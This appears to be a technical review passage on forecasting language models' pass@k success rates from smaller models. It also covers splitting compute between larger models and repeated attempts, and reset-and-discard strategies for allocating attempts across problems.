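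Some tasks improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues looked at eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the exponent increased with model size, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. The other three had missing values because the smallest models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues proved that needing several steps to go right, a common explanation for sudden improvement, would have the opposite effect, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits progress. They suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data well, though they call their test superficial. They did not try to forecast these tasks.

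### Three laws for Pythia

The GPT-4 and PassUntil forecasts were for the success rate of a single attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues extended this kind of forecast to pass@k in their study of pretraining. They used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) per size. They tested each checkpoint on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH at a temperature of 1, with k up to 10,000. They chose Pythia because they knew of no other public family with so many checkpoints, a known number of training tokens for each, and training compute that spans five powers of ten.

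They fitted three laws, each for -log(pass@k):

1. The compute law is E + A/C^α, where C is training compute.
2. The parameters-and-tokens law is E + A/N^β + B/D^γ, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
3. The reference-solution law is E + A × (-log G)^κ, where G is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions.

Each law has its own constants for every k. E is the floor that would remain however much compute went into training.

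On GSM8K, the floor in the compute law falls from about 2 for small k to practically zero by k = 100. The exponent α rises from about 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000, so ten times as much compute reduces the part of -log(pass@k) above the floor by 24% at k = 1 and by 58% at k = 10,000. The constant A also grows by about four orders of magnitude, but this means little by itself because C has about 20 digits, so a small increase in the exponent has to be offset by a huge increase in A.

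A floor of 2 implies that no amount of compute could raise pass@1 above 13.5%. The parameters-and-tokens law has a higher floor, 3.87, which implies a limit of 2.1%. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, although GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set, so these can't be limits of the benchmark. At best, they are specific to Pythia's training data and settings. Results from weak models may instead not provide enough information to locate the floor.

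Schaeffer and colleagues found a floor of about 0.45 on MATH even at k = 10,000, which implies a maximum pass rate of 64%. They interpret the floor as a sign that MATH is harder. But in the data from Brown and colleagues, the fitted curve for Pythia-12B reaches 87% on MATH at the same k. The two groups collected their attempts separately, so the floor may depend on the settings and the sample of problems as much as on difficulty. The exponent on MATH rises to about 0.58 at k = 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues think it is higher than on GSM8K because the models have more problems left to solve.

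The first two laws are closely related. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. If the developer always picks the split with the lowest predicted -log(pass@k), the parameters-and-tokens law turns into the compute law, with

1/α = 1/β + 1/γ

For example, if β and γ are both 0.6, α is 0.3. The compute law therefore works best when all the models divide their compute well between parameters and tokens, which Pythia's models didn't. With 300 billion training tokens, the largest had 25 tokens per parameter and the smallest would have had more than 21,000. Schaeffer and colleagues left out the most extreme checkpoints, but the remaining differences in this ratio help explain why the parameters-and-tokens law fitted the data more closely.

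### How far ahead the laws could forecast

A close fit to known results doesn't show that a law can predict new ones, so Schaeffer and colleagues ran backtests with the fully trained Pythia-12B as the target.

1. Choose a limit on training compute and keep only the checkpoints below it.
2. Fit the law to those checkpoints for one value of k.
3. Extend the law to the target and compare the prediction with the measured result.
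4. Raise the limit and repeat.

For the compute law on GSM8K, the forecasts at k = 1 and k = 100 became usable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, with the error settling at about 10%. At k = 10,000, the fit needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the error settled somewhere below 100%. The fitted constants changed a lot until the fit included models within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute.

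These percentages are relative to -log(pass@k), not to pass@k. If the forecast is too pessimistic by a relative error e, the predicted pass@k is the true value raised to the power 1 + e.

| True pass@k | Forecast with a 10% error | Forecast with a 100% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.980 |

When the true pass rate is 2%, overestimating −log(pass rate) by 10% is serious because it makes the predicted pass rate about a third too low. When the true pass@k is 0.9, even a 100% overestimate of −log(pass@k) gives a prediction of 0.81. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about the score, but the predicted share of unsolved problems is then 19%, almost double the true 10%.

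The errors at k = 10,000 are large partly because the benchmark is small. With that many attempts, the best models solve nearly all of the 128 GSM8K problems. If the forecast was two unsolved problems and the actual number was one, the relative error would be about 100%.

The parameters-and-tokens law gave usable forecasts from models within 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target. Although it fit more closely than the compute law, its forecasts of Pythia-12B were only slightly more accurate at small k and no more accurate at larger k.

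The reference-solution law had similar errors, but its constants were far more stable. On GSM8K, they stayed nearly the same even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider promising for long-range forecasts. However, the law requires the target model's probability of writing the reference solutions. Before training, a developer would have to forecast that probability too, and any error would carry over to pass@k. The constants were also less stable on MATH, where they held only within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The compute law's exponent was more stable on that benchmark, over three orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why.

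### One formula for compute and attempts

A separate fit for every k ignores the connection between neighbouring values of k. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, uses a single formula for HumanEval:

log(-log pass@k) = c + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The slope against log C is α + δ log k at a fixed k, and the slope against log k is β + δ log C at a fixed amount of compute. The last term therefore makes pass@k improve faster with extra attempts for models with more compute, and faster with compute when k is large. The Pythia results show both effects. In the data from Brown and colleagues, the fitted exponent in k nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. In the backtest study, the exponent in compute triples from k = 1 to k = 10,000.

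The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula using models trained with fewer than 6 × 10^21 operations and values of k up to 32, then tested it on the remaining results. The predicted pass rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, or about 8% of the true value. The largest model used only 6.7 times as much compute as the cutoff for fitting, so this forecast extrapolates much less far than the one for GPT-4.

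Apple's formula has no floor, even at k = 1, while the Pythia laws have a high one. The training data may explain the difference, since a quarter of Apple's was code or mathematical reasoning. Models the researchers trained only on general web text did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A law fitted to one mixture of data therefore can't predict the pass rates of a model trained on another.

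They also tested whether it helps to forecast the loss first and then convert it into accuracy. Across their benchmarks, this two-stage method had an average relative error of more than 6% for single-attempt accuracy, compared with 2% for a power law fitted directly to the accuracy. The two-stage method often fitted the known results better but predicted the larger models worse, because errors in the forecast loss grew when it was converted into accuracy. But the direct method needs models with a measurable score, so the researchers left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance.

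### Forecasting the difficulty distribution

The pass@k curve depends on how success probabilities are spread over the problems, so another approach is to forecast that spread. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, assume a beta distribution whose shape depends on the model's loss. They first predict the loss L from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Then they calculate

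average success probability μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁(L - θ₀)))

concentration ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄L)

and set a = μν and b = (1 - μ)ν. The five θ values are fitted to existing models. The closed formula for the beta distribution then gives pass@k for any k, including for models that nobody has trained.

The concentration ν measures how closely the success probabilities cluster around their average, and it strongly affects pass@k when k is large. Suppose a small model has an average success probability of 10% and a concentration of 4, and the larger model's average is 20%.

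| Model | Pass@1 | Concentration | Tail exponent a | Failure rate at k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Large, same concentration | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Large, lower concentration | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 7% |

A perfect forecast of pass@1 would leave open whether the larger model fails on 1% or 7% of the problems after 1000 attempts.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the model to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight tasks simple enough for models of that size. They used it mainly to decide how large a model to train when the number of attempts is known. They also tried a simpler law that adds a power of k to a standard formula for the loss. This law predicts that extra attempts lower the loss by the same amount for every model, which doesn't agree with the results for Pythia or HumanEval. The comparison isn't exact, because the law's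 loss is the average of -log(pass@k) over problems rather than -log of the benchmark's pass@k.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, keep track of individual problems instead. Their method comes from item response theory, which designers of human examinations use to compare people who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability and each problem a difficulty, and fits all of these numbers together:

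p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 0 has a 0.7% chance, p, of solving a problem with a difficulty of 5 in one attempt, and a model with an ability of 2 has a 4.7% chance. An extended version adds a number for each problem that controls how sharply p rises with ability. Averaging 1 - (1 - p)^k over the problems gives pass@k, so predicting it for a new model requires only an estimate of that model's ability.

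Truong and colleagues predict a larger model's performance using their finding that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They tested this on 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 multiple-choice questions by predicting which of several training-data mixtures would give the best billion-parameter model. With only 50 questions per benchmark for each new checkpoint, the method matched or beat traditional scaling laws on seven of the ten benchmarks. It found no useful trend on the other three because nearly all their questions were about equally hard.

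The test of pass@k was separate and much smaller, with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts per question. The method estimated the questions' difficulties from eight of the models. For the other four, it predicted the whole pass@k curve from 50 attempts per question, usually with smaller errors than a traditional calculation. Abilities estimated on easier questions, such as the 2024 AIME, also gave good predictions for harder ones, such as the 2025 AIME.

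The traditional calculation was a weak baseline because it put the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k, which treats every problem with no observed success as impossible. A beta-binomial fit would have been a better comparison. Truong and colleagues also removed questions with extremely low success rates because they don't help distinguish models, but these questions determine pass@k at large k. They tested the link from compute to ability only on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how well the combined method would predict a larger model's pass@k.

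In the basic version of the item response model, a rise in ability multiplies all small success probabilities by the same factor. On hard problems, this leaves the tail exponent unchanged and shifts the pass@k curve horizontally when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis, much as Brown and colleagues saw within model families. In the beta model of Roberts and colleagues, the tail exponent can differ between language models. The two approaches could agree at every k that an evaluator can practically measure and still give very different forecasts at much larger k.

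### Giving small models hints

Sampling until success takes a lot of compute when a small model needs a million attempts to solve a problem. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead make the problems easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, without the final answer, and varying how much of it the model sees. A hint level of H = 0 is the original benchmark. One type of hint shows the first part of the solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third type mixes the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution.

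Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level even for models that scored near zero without hints. van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to all the small models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A - L) × S(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here S(x) is 1/(1 + e^(-x)), L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is a minimum score. The forecast for a larger model is the value of the fitted formula at H = 0 and that model's compute. The formula assumes that a given increase in the hint has the same effect as multiplying training compute by some factor, and that this factor is the same for every model.

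They tested it on Delphi, a recent series of open models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, built for studying scaling. The largest was trained with 10^23 operations and solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. The forecast based on the mixed token probabilities came within 3 percentage points of that score, using only models with at most a thousandth of the compute. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. A two-stage forecast from small models, with the loss as the intermediate step, did no better because the second stage had only scores near zero to fit.

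Random variation between training runs made a large difference to the forecasts. Below the largest size, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three models with different random seeds for each amount of compute. Some of these models came from the original Delphi series, and they trained the others themselves. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one model for each amount of compute.

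They also applied the first two types of hint to four families of post-trained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) on the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 percentage points without hints to 4.3 with them. For one Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%, the forecast without hints was almost 100%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. The forecasts with hints averaged the results for the two types of hint. On Delphi, one type tended to be too low and the other too high, so the average was more accurate because their errors happened to cancel.

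Extra attempts can also serve as a hint. If H is set to log₂(k), then H = 0 is the original benchmark with one attempt, and raising H by 1 doubles the number of attempts. A small model with a pass@1 near zero may have a measurable pass@32, which the fitted formula can use to predict a larger model's pass@1. This method generally predicted better than the ordinary curve without hints, but worse than the average of the other two types of hint.

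One reason may be that pass@k adds little new information, since it comes from the same attempts as pass@1. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that a hint can't improve the best possible forecast if the hinted score depends only on the unhinted one. If every problem were equally hard, pass@k would depend only on pass@1, so it couldn't improve the forecast either. In practice, pass@k also depends on how difficulty varies across problems, which is useful information but may not reflect what determines a larger model's pass@1. When the team ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by average accuracy and by pass@50, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

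A constant exchange rate is also doubtful for attempts. In the fitted MATH curves for Pythia, a small model needed a greater multiple of a larger model's attempts to match it as coverage rose.

Hints require correct worked solutions. For the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues got these from stronger models. To forecast performance on problems that no existing model can solve, a developer would need people to write the solutions.

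### Applying the results to current models

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and unreliable when they came from small models. It also notes that small experiments contributed to disagreements between the leading studies even for loss, which is easier to predict than pass@k.

The successful forecasts of pass rates also cover quite different distances.

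| Model predicted | Its compute, relative to the largest model in the fit | Attempts (k) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | at least 1,000 times | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues' largest model | about 2.6 times | 1 |
| Pythia-12B | up to about 100 times | 1 to 100 |
| Pythia-12B | up to about 30 times | 10,000 |
| Apple's largest model | up to 6.7 times | 1 to more than 32 |
| Delphi's largest model | 1,000 times | 1 |

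Both forecasts across a factor of 1,000 are for a single attempt. The evidence for large k comes mainly from Pythia, a family of old, weak models, and none of these forecasts covers a post-trained model at large k.

The benchmarks also limit these forecasts. GSM8K and HumanEval are now easy for leading models, so a forecast for them would mostly concern the few problems they still fail, some of which may have faulty answers or tests. A harder benchmark would have its own floor and exponents, as the differences between GSM8K and MATH show. Forecasts for another benchmark or model family shouldn't use the numbers from Pythia.

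The laws for Pythia and HumanEval are based on models straight from pretraining, before the post-training that precedes release. The Apple researchers warn that this later training could change the results enough to require new formulas. Roberts and colleagues found that their conclusions about model size held after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because it can raise pass@1 more than it raises pass@k at large k. The hinted forecasts included post-trained families, but each had only five or six models, and van Adrichem and colleagues point out that the families were not built as controlled series. Some of the error may therefore come from differences in how the companies trained each size.

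A developer can reduce these problems by training the small models with the same data, the same ratio of parameters to tokens, and the same post-training as the planned model, and by using several random seeds for each size. The most useful check is a backtest that covers the same increase in compute as the real forecast. If the new model will have 100 times the compute of the largest existing one, the developer should try to predict the largest existing model's pass@k using only models with at most 1/100 of its compute. For a forecast at k = 10,000, the backtest should also use k = 10,000, because the Pythia forecasts stayed accurate over a smaller increase in compute at that k than at k = 100.

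## Dividing compute between a larger model and more attempts

A user with a fixed compute budget can run a larger model or sample more attempts from a smaller one. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token of an answer. One attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about as much compute as 70 attempts of the same length by a model with 1 billion.

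On a problem that the large model would solve half the time, the small model with p = 0.01 has a 0.505 chance of at least one success in its 70 attempts, so the two choices are about equal. With p = 0.003, the chance is only 0.19, and the large model is clearly better.

For a whole benchmark, the small model's average success probability isn't enough to decide between more attempts and a larger model. If the small model has p = 0.02 on half of the problems and p = 0 on the rest, its average is still 0.01, but its pass@70 falls to 0.378.

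This simple count also omits some of the compute that repeated sampling can require. If the small model's answers are twice as long, the same budget allows only 35 attempts, and at p = 0.01 the chance of success drops from 0.505 to 0.30. If running the tests on each answer takes as much compute as one of the small model's attempts, the budget again allows about 35 attempts, while the large model needs only one test run.

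The small model can make more attempts with the same compute if it processes the prompt once and reuses the result for each attempt. With a 1,000-token prompt and 1,000-token answers, one attempt by the large model uses as much compute as 139 attempts by the small one.

### Small and large models at equal cost

In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-70B-Instruct at equal inference compute, counting the prompt only once per problem. On GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, the smaller model had higher coverage at every budget. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

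Single-attempt success rates from the same data, reported in *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), help explain the difference. On MATH, the average success probability was 0.268 for the small model and 0.479 for the large one, which uses almost nine times as much compute per token. On CodeContests, the averages were 0.021 and 0.074, and the small model's successes were concentrated on a few problems. Even with an average of 16 attempts per problem and no further attempts at solved ones, the small model solved only 5.5% of the problems. One attempt per problem by the large model solved 7.4% with about half the compute.

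Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for every model.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Price per attempt | Issues solved | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $51 |

One GPT-4o attempt cost as much as 18 DeepSeek attempts, so a comparison at equal price would have favoured DeepSeek even more. However, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempt among the five, and a programmer with a new bug report often has no such tests. The models and prices are also long out of date.

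A weaker model given repeated attempts can still solve more tasks than a stronger model given one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7% and a pass@20 of 89.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5%. But many failed attempts ended normally after changing the records, so a real business would have trouble recognising and undoing the failures. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on all 20 attempts for 10.9% of tasks, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5.

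### Long answers make small models less of a bargain

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. For each new token, the model reads its KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the preceding text. The estimate of 2N operations per token leaves out this reading and the calculations that use the cache.

In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) include both in a single measure of resource use, part of which grows with the square of the answer's length. They estimate that for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, working with the cache uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the calculations with the model's parameters.

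Smaller models have smaller caches, but not in proportion to their parameter counts. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes 8 GB, compared with 3.5 GB for the smaller model. If we counted only the work of reading the cache, one attempt by the larger model would equal about two by the smaller one, instead of 53.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on the 2024 AIME. When they counted only arithmetic, making many attempts with a small model was the most efficient way to reach high coverage. When they also counted memory access, it was better to increase the model size to 14 billion parameters before adding more attempts. For a family of models distilled from DeepSeek R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

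These thresholds depend on the model family and the hardware, here NVIDIA's B200 chip. Sparse attention could also shift them, because the model reads only part of its cache and so needs fewer resources for long attempts. But the general problem affects any comparison that uses 2Nk for long answers, including the scaling laws below.

### Choosing a model's size before training it

A developer who expects to make many attempts per problem can take this into account before training. Roberts and colleagues propose train-to-test scaling laws, which choose the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. The choice has to respect two limits:

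6ND ≤ C_train

2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_train is the training budget, and C_inf is the inference budget per generated token, summed over all attempts at one problem. A smaller model can train on more tokens within C_train and make more attempts within C_inf. Because the two budgets are separate, the laws don't determine how to divide a single sum of money between training and inference.

The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. This ratio gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Researchers call training beyond this ratio overtraining, although companies do it deliberately to make models cheaper to run. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter.

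The first of the two train-to-test laws adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of -log(pass@k) over the problems, and the other letters apart from N, D and k are constants fitted to existing models. If the developer uses both budgets in full, D is C_train/(6N) and k is C_inf/(2N). Then only N is left to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C_train)^β + G(2N/C_inf)^γ

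As the model size N grows, the A term falls and the B and G terms rise. Without the G term, the best N is the Chinchilla optimum. Because the G term rises with N, including it makes the best model smaller.

In the formula, a larger inference budget shrinks the G term, which weakens the case for a small model. That case is strongest when the budget is tight and a large model could make only one or two attempts. But Roberts and colleagues found that the recommended amount of overtraining changed relatively little across the inference budgets they tried.

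The second law predicts pass@k itself, using the beta distribution from the previous section, whose average and concentration depend on the predicted loss. Using the loss to predict only the average success probability μ, and then calculating 1 - (1 - μ)^k, would overestimate pass@k whenever problems differ in difficulty, because this formula treats them all as equally hard.

The naive formula's error is zero for one attempt and can be large for many, which biases the choice towards small models. Suppose a small model has an average success probability of 0.1 and a concentration of 4. For 27 attempts, the naive formula gives 0.942 and the beta formula gives 0.588. A larger model that solved 70% of the problems in its only attempt would be the better choice, but the naive formula would favour the small model.

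### How well the train-to-test laws are supported

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to their 106 models, which had fewer than a billion parameters each and were trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Four of the eight tasks came from existing benchmarks, one on predicting the last word of a passage and three on answering science questions. The other four were synthetic sets of 1,000 short questions about facts, arithmetic, cause and effect, and the positions of objects.

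They first checked whether the laws could predict overtrained models' results. They fitted the laws to 85 models from an existing study of Chinchilla scaling, then tested them on 21 overtrained models (16 in one place in the paper) that they had trained themselves. The average relative error was 2.8% for the law with the added term and 8.4% for the beta version. Both laws predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

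They then compared the best overtrained model with the measured Chinchilla optimum for each task. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 operations per token. The inference budget determines the numbers of attempts below.

| Task | Overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla optimum | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 37 million parameters, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455 million, about 2 attempts | 27.3% |
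| Arithmetic reasoning | 37 million, 27 attempts | 57.9% | 901 million, about 1 attempt | 18.4% |
| Simple facts | 84 million, about 12 attempts | 14.6% | 901 million, about 1 attempt | 5.8% |
| Elementary science (ARC-Easy) | 149 million, about 7 attempts | 0.14% | 611 million, about 2 attempts | 0.07% |

The overtrained model performed better on all eight tasks. The smallest model in the table was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. On five tasks, the Chinchilla optimum was the largest model available, so a larger one might have done better.

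Roberts and colleagues calculated these scores by taking p as the probability that a model gave to the exact text of the correct answer, instead of sampling attempts and marking them. This method can measure very small probabilities precisely, but it counts a correct answer in different words as a failure, which may partly explain the tiny scores on science questions. The calculation also assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute.

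Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the three science benchmarks using two methods, one that trained on questions and answers together and one that trained only on the answers. The overtrained models still scored higher in all six comparisons. With the second method, they scored 66.8% against 57.6% on SciQ and 8.2% against 3.4% on ARC-Easy. The best amount of overtraining was slightly lower than before fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. These experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

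The recommendation for large models requires a very long extrapolation. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10^25 training operations, about 390,000 times the compute of the largest training run in their data. The longest successful pass-rate forecasts in the previous section extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000. At 10^25 operations, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. A ratio of 1,000 tokens per parameter would give 41 billion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, and the formula assumes that a developer can find that much equally useful text.

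The results make a good case for small, overtrained models below a billion parameters, on simple tasks with short answers. For frontier models that write long answers, the direction of the advice is plausible, but the recommended sizes are largely untested. Counting memory access would probably move the optimum towards larger models. Roberts and colleagues list larger experiments and a better model of the resources used in inference as future work.

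### Spreading attempts over many problems

The comparisons so far mostly give every problem the same number of attempts. With a verifier, a user can stop working on a problem once it is solved and use the remaining budget on other problems. Meir and colleagues measure performance in this setting with coverage@cost, the expected number of different problems solved for a given total of attempts, tokens or dollars. Unlike pass@k, coverage@cost depends on the order in which the user tries the problems.

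Finishing each problem before starting the next wastes attempts when the tail exponent is below 1, as an earlier section explained. The table gives results for an unlimited supply of problems whose success probabilities follow Beta(0.5, 0.5).

| Total attempts | Solved when finishing each problem first | Solved with one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 112 | 5,000 |
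| 100,000 | 356 | 50,000 |

Each failed attempt at a problem is evidence that the problem is hard, so an untried problem is a better choice for the next attempt. The same reasoning applies after every unsolved problem has had one failed attempt, and it leads to reset-and-discard, the procedure described earlier, which makes one attempt at each unsolved problem per round.

The ICML 2026 version of the work is titled *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling*. The proof that one attempt per turn is best holds for any difficulty distribution. It also covers imperfect verifiers whose false positive and false negative rates sum to less than 1, although false positives reduce the advantage.

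The pass@k curve is enough to predict how many attempts are saved by retrying only unsolved problems. With m problems, r complete rounds solve about m × pass@r of them. The expected number of attempts is m times the sum of 1 - pass@k for k from 0 to r - 1, where pass@0 is 0. For 1,000 problems whose success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, ten rounds solve about 824 problems in about 3,524 attempts. Making ten attempts at every problem would solve the same number but take 10,000 attempts.

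If every problem must be solved, the order of attempts doesn't change the total, because each problem needs the same number of attempts regardless of when they happen. The policy saves attempts only when some problems can remain unsolved.

### What reset-and-discard gained in experiments

Meir and colleagues simulated different policies by reshuffling recorded attempts. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The policy in the middle column makes up to four attempts at each problem before moving to the next.

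| Average attempts per problem | Until solved | Four per turn | One per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 19.8% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 59.2% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 39.8% | 83.6% | 88.2% |

With a budget of one attempt per problem, reset-and-discard solves almost seven times as many problems as working on each problem until it is solved, because that policy hasn't reached most of the problems yet. With a budget of five, it solves 2.2 times as many, and a policy that takes four attempts at a time is less than five percentage points behind it. The largest savings are therefore relative to a policy with no cap on attempts, which a careful user would probably avoid anyway.

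The savings were larger for a coding agent. Meir and colleagues used the 250 recorded sessions per issue from Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench Lite experiment, after removing 34 issues with inconsistent tests. Solving a quarter of the remaining 266 issues took 922 sessions with reset-and-discard and 16,165 when the agent finished each issue before starting the next. For targets of 5% to 25% of issues solved, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer sessions and cost 18 to 38 times less. The estimated tail exponent was only 0.12, so a few issues could use up a great many sessions.

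A disadvantage of switching between problems is that the computer may have to process the prompt again each time. Meir and colleagues estimated the effect on GSM8K by assuming that reset-and-discard processed the prompt again at every switch, while the other policy processed it only once per problem. With the same processor time, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 95.6% of the problems with reset-and-discard, compared with 50.0% without it.

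They also tried showing the model its previous wrong answer before it tried again. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25.1% to 39.9% when it stayed with one problem at a time, at an average of one attempt per problem. Reset-and-discard reached 93.2% at the same budget without feedback, and adding feedback did not substantially improve it. A wrong answer on GSM8K gives a model little to learn from, so feedback may be more useful in programming, where error messages can locate a bug.

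### Using information about difficulty

Reset-and-discard assumes that the user knows only how many attempts at each problem have failed. If the user knows each problem's success probability p, one more attempt at a problem that has already had k attempts adds p(1 - p)^k to the expected number of problems solved. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that when the numbers of attempts must be fixed in advance, assigning each successive attempt to the problem with the largest gain gives the exact optimum.

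With 30 attempts for the three-problem benchmark, this rule assigns 6 to the easy problem, 24 to the middle one and none to the hard one. The expected coverage is 0.564, compared with 0.470 when each problem gets ten attempts. The hard problem would receive attempts only with a much larger budget, because its first attempt would add only 0.001.

In a survey of 221 papers, Bae found at least 13 whose methods always give the hardest problems the most attempts. The best such rule captured at least half of the possible improvement over equal allocation on benchmarks that a model mostly solves, but at most 13% on benchmarks that it mostly fails, even when Bae supplied the true success probabilities.

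Good information about individual problems can help a lot when a verifier is available. With attempts made in rounds, averaging 16 per problem, Pythia-1.4B solved 14.1% of a set of MATH problems. Using Pythia-6.9B's past results on the same problems to choose which problem to attempt each time raised this to 26.6%. Without information about individual problems, none of the methods Bae tested beat rounds by more than 0.3 percentage points.

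Information that was easier to obtain was much less useful. When strong language models rated the problems' difficulty from their text, the Pythia models gained at most 1.7 points. Information from another model can also reduce the number of problems solved when few remain unsolved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 91% of a set of hard MATH problems in rounds. Relying fully on a larger model's past results lowered this by 4.2 points with one standard method and 10.9 with another, because it withheld attempts from the few problems that still needed them. Past results are therefore most useful for a benchmark that a developer runs repeatedly, and rounds are a safer default for new problems.

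### When to buy more attempts

Meir and colleagues also recommend using reset-and-discard to combine models, by running a small model first and sending only the unsolved problems to a larger one. In their price comparison, the small model was cheapest throughout, but it was the only model that used reset-and-discard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

The best mix of models and attempts also changes with the budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) tested a policy that chooses which model to call next under a fixed budget. On MATH problems, as the budget grew, the policy first made more second attempts, then made fewer calls as it began with stronger models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, retries remained common because first attempts failed more often.

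A user can make the decision as follows.

1. Check that a verifier can recognise a success. Without one, extra attempts may achieve little. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that voting and reward models improved the score only from 38.7% to 39.8% between 100 and 10,000 attempts.
2. Measure each model's pass@k and full cost per attempt on a sample of the real problems. Include the prompt, the whole answer and the verification, and use prices or processor time if the answers are long.
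3. Start with the model that solves the most problems per dollar, and run it in rounds, dropping the solved problems.
4. After each round, try the larger model on a random sample of the unsolved problems. Its overall pass@1 would be too optimistic, because the easy problems have gone.
5. For each model, divide the share of these problems that it is likely to solve in one more attempt by its cost per attempt. Continue with the model that has the higher ratio, and stop when another solved problem would cost more than it is worth.

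Suppose that the small model's success probabilities follow Beta(0.5, 0.5) and that it attempts each unsolved problem once per round. After r rounds, its next attempt solves an average of 0.5/(1 + r) of the remaining problems. If an attempt by the larger model uses 20 times as much compute and solves 40% of the remaining problems, the small model solves more problems per unit of compute for the first 24 rounds. After those rounds, it has made an average of about 5.5 attempts per problem, and about 11% of the problems are left for the larger model.

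## Comparing pass@k curves before and after reinforcement learning

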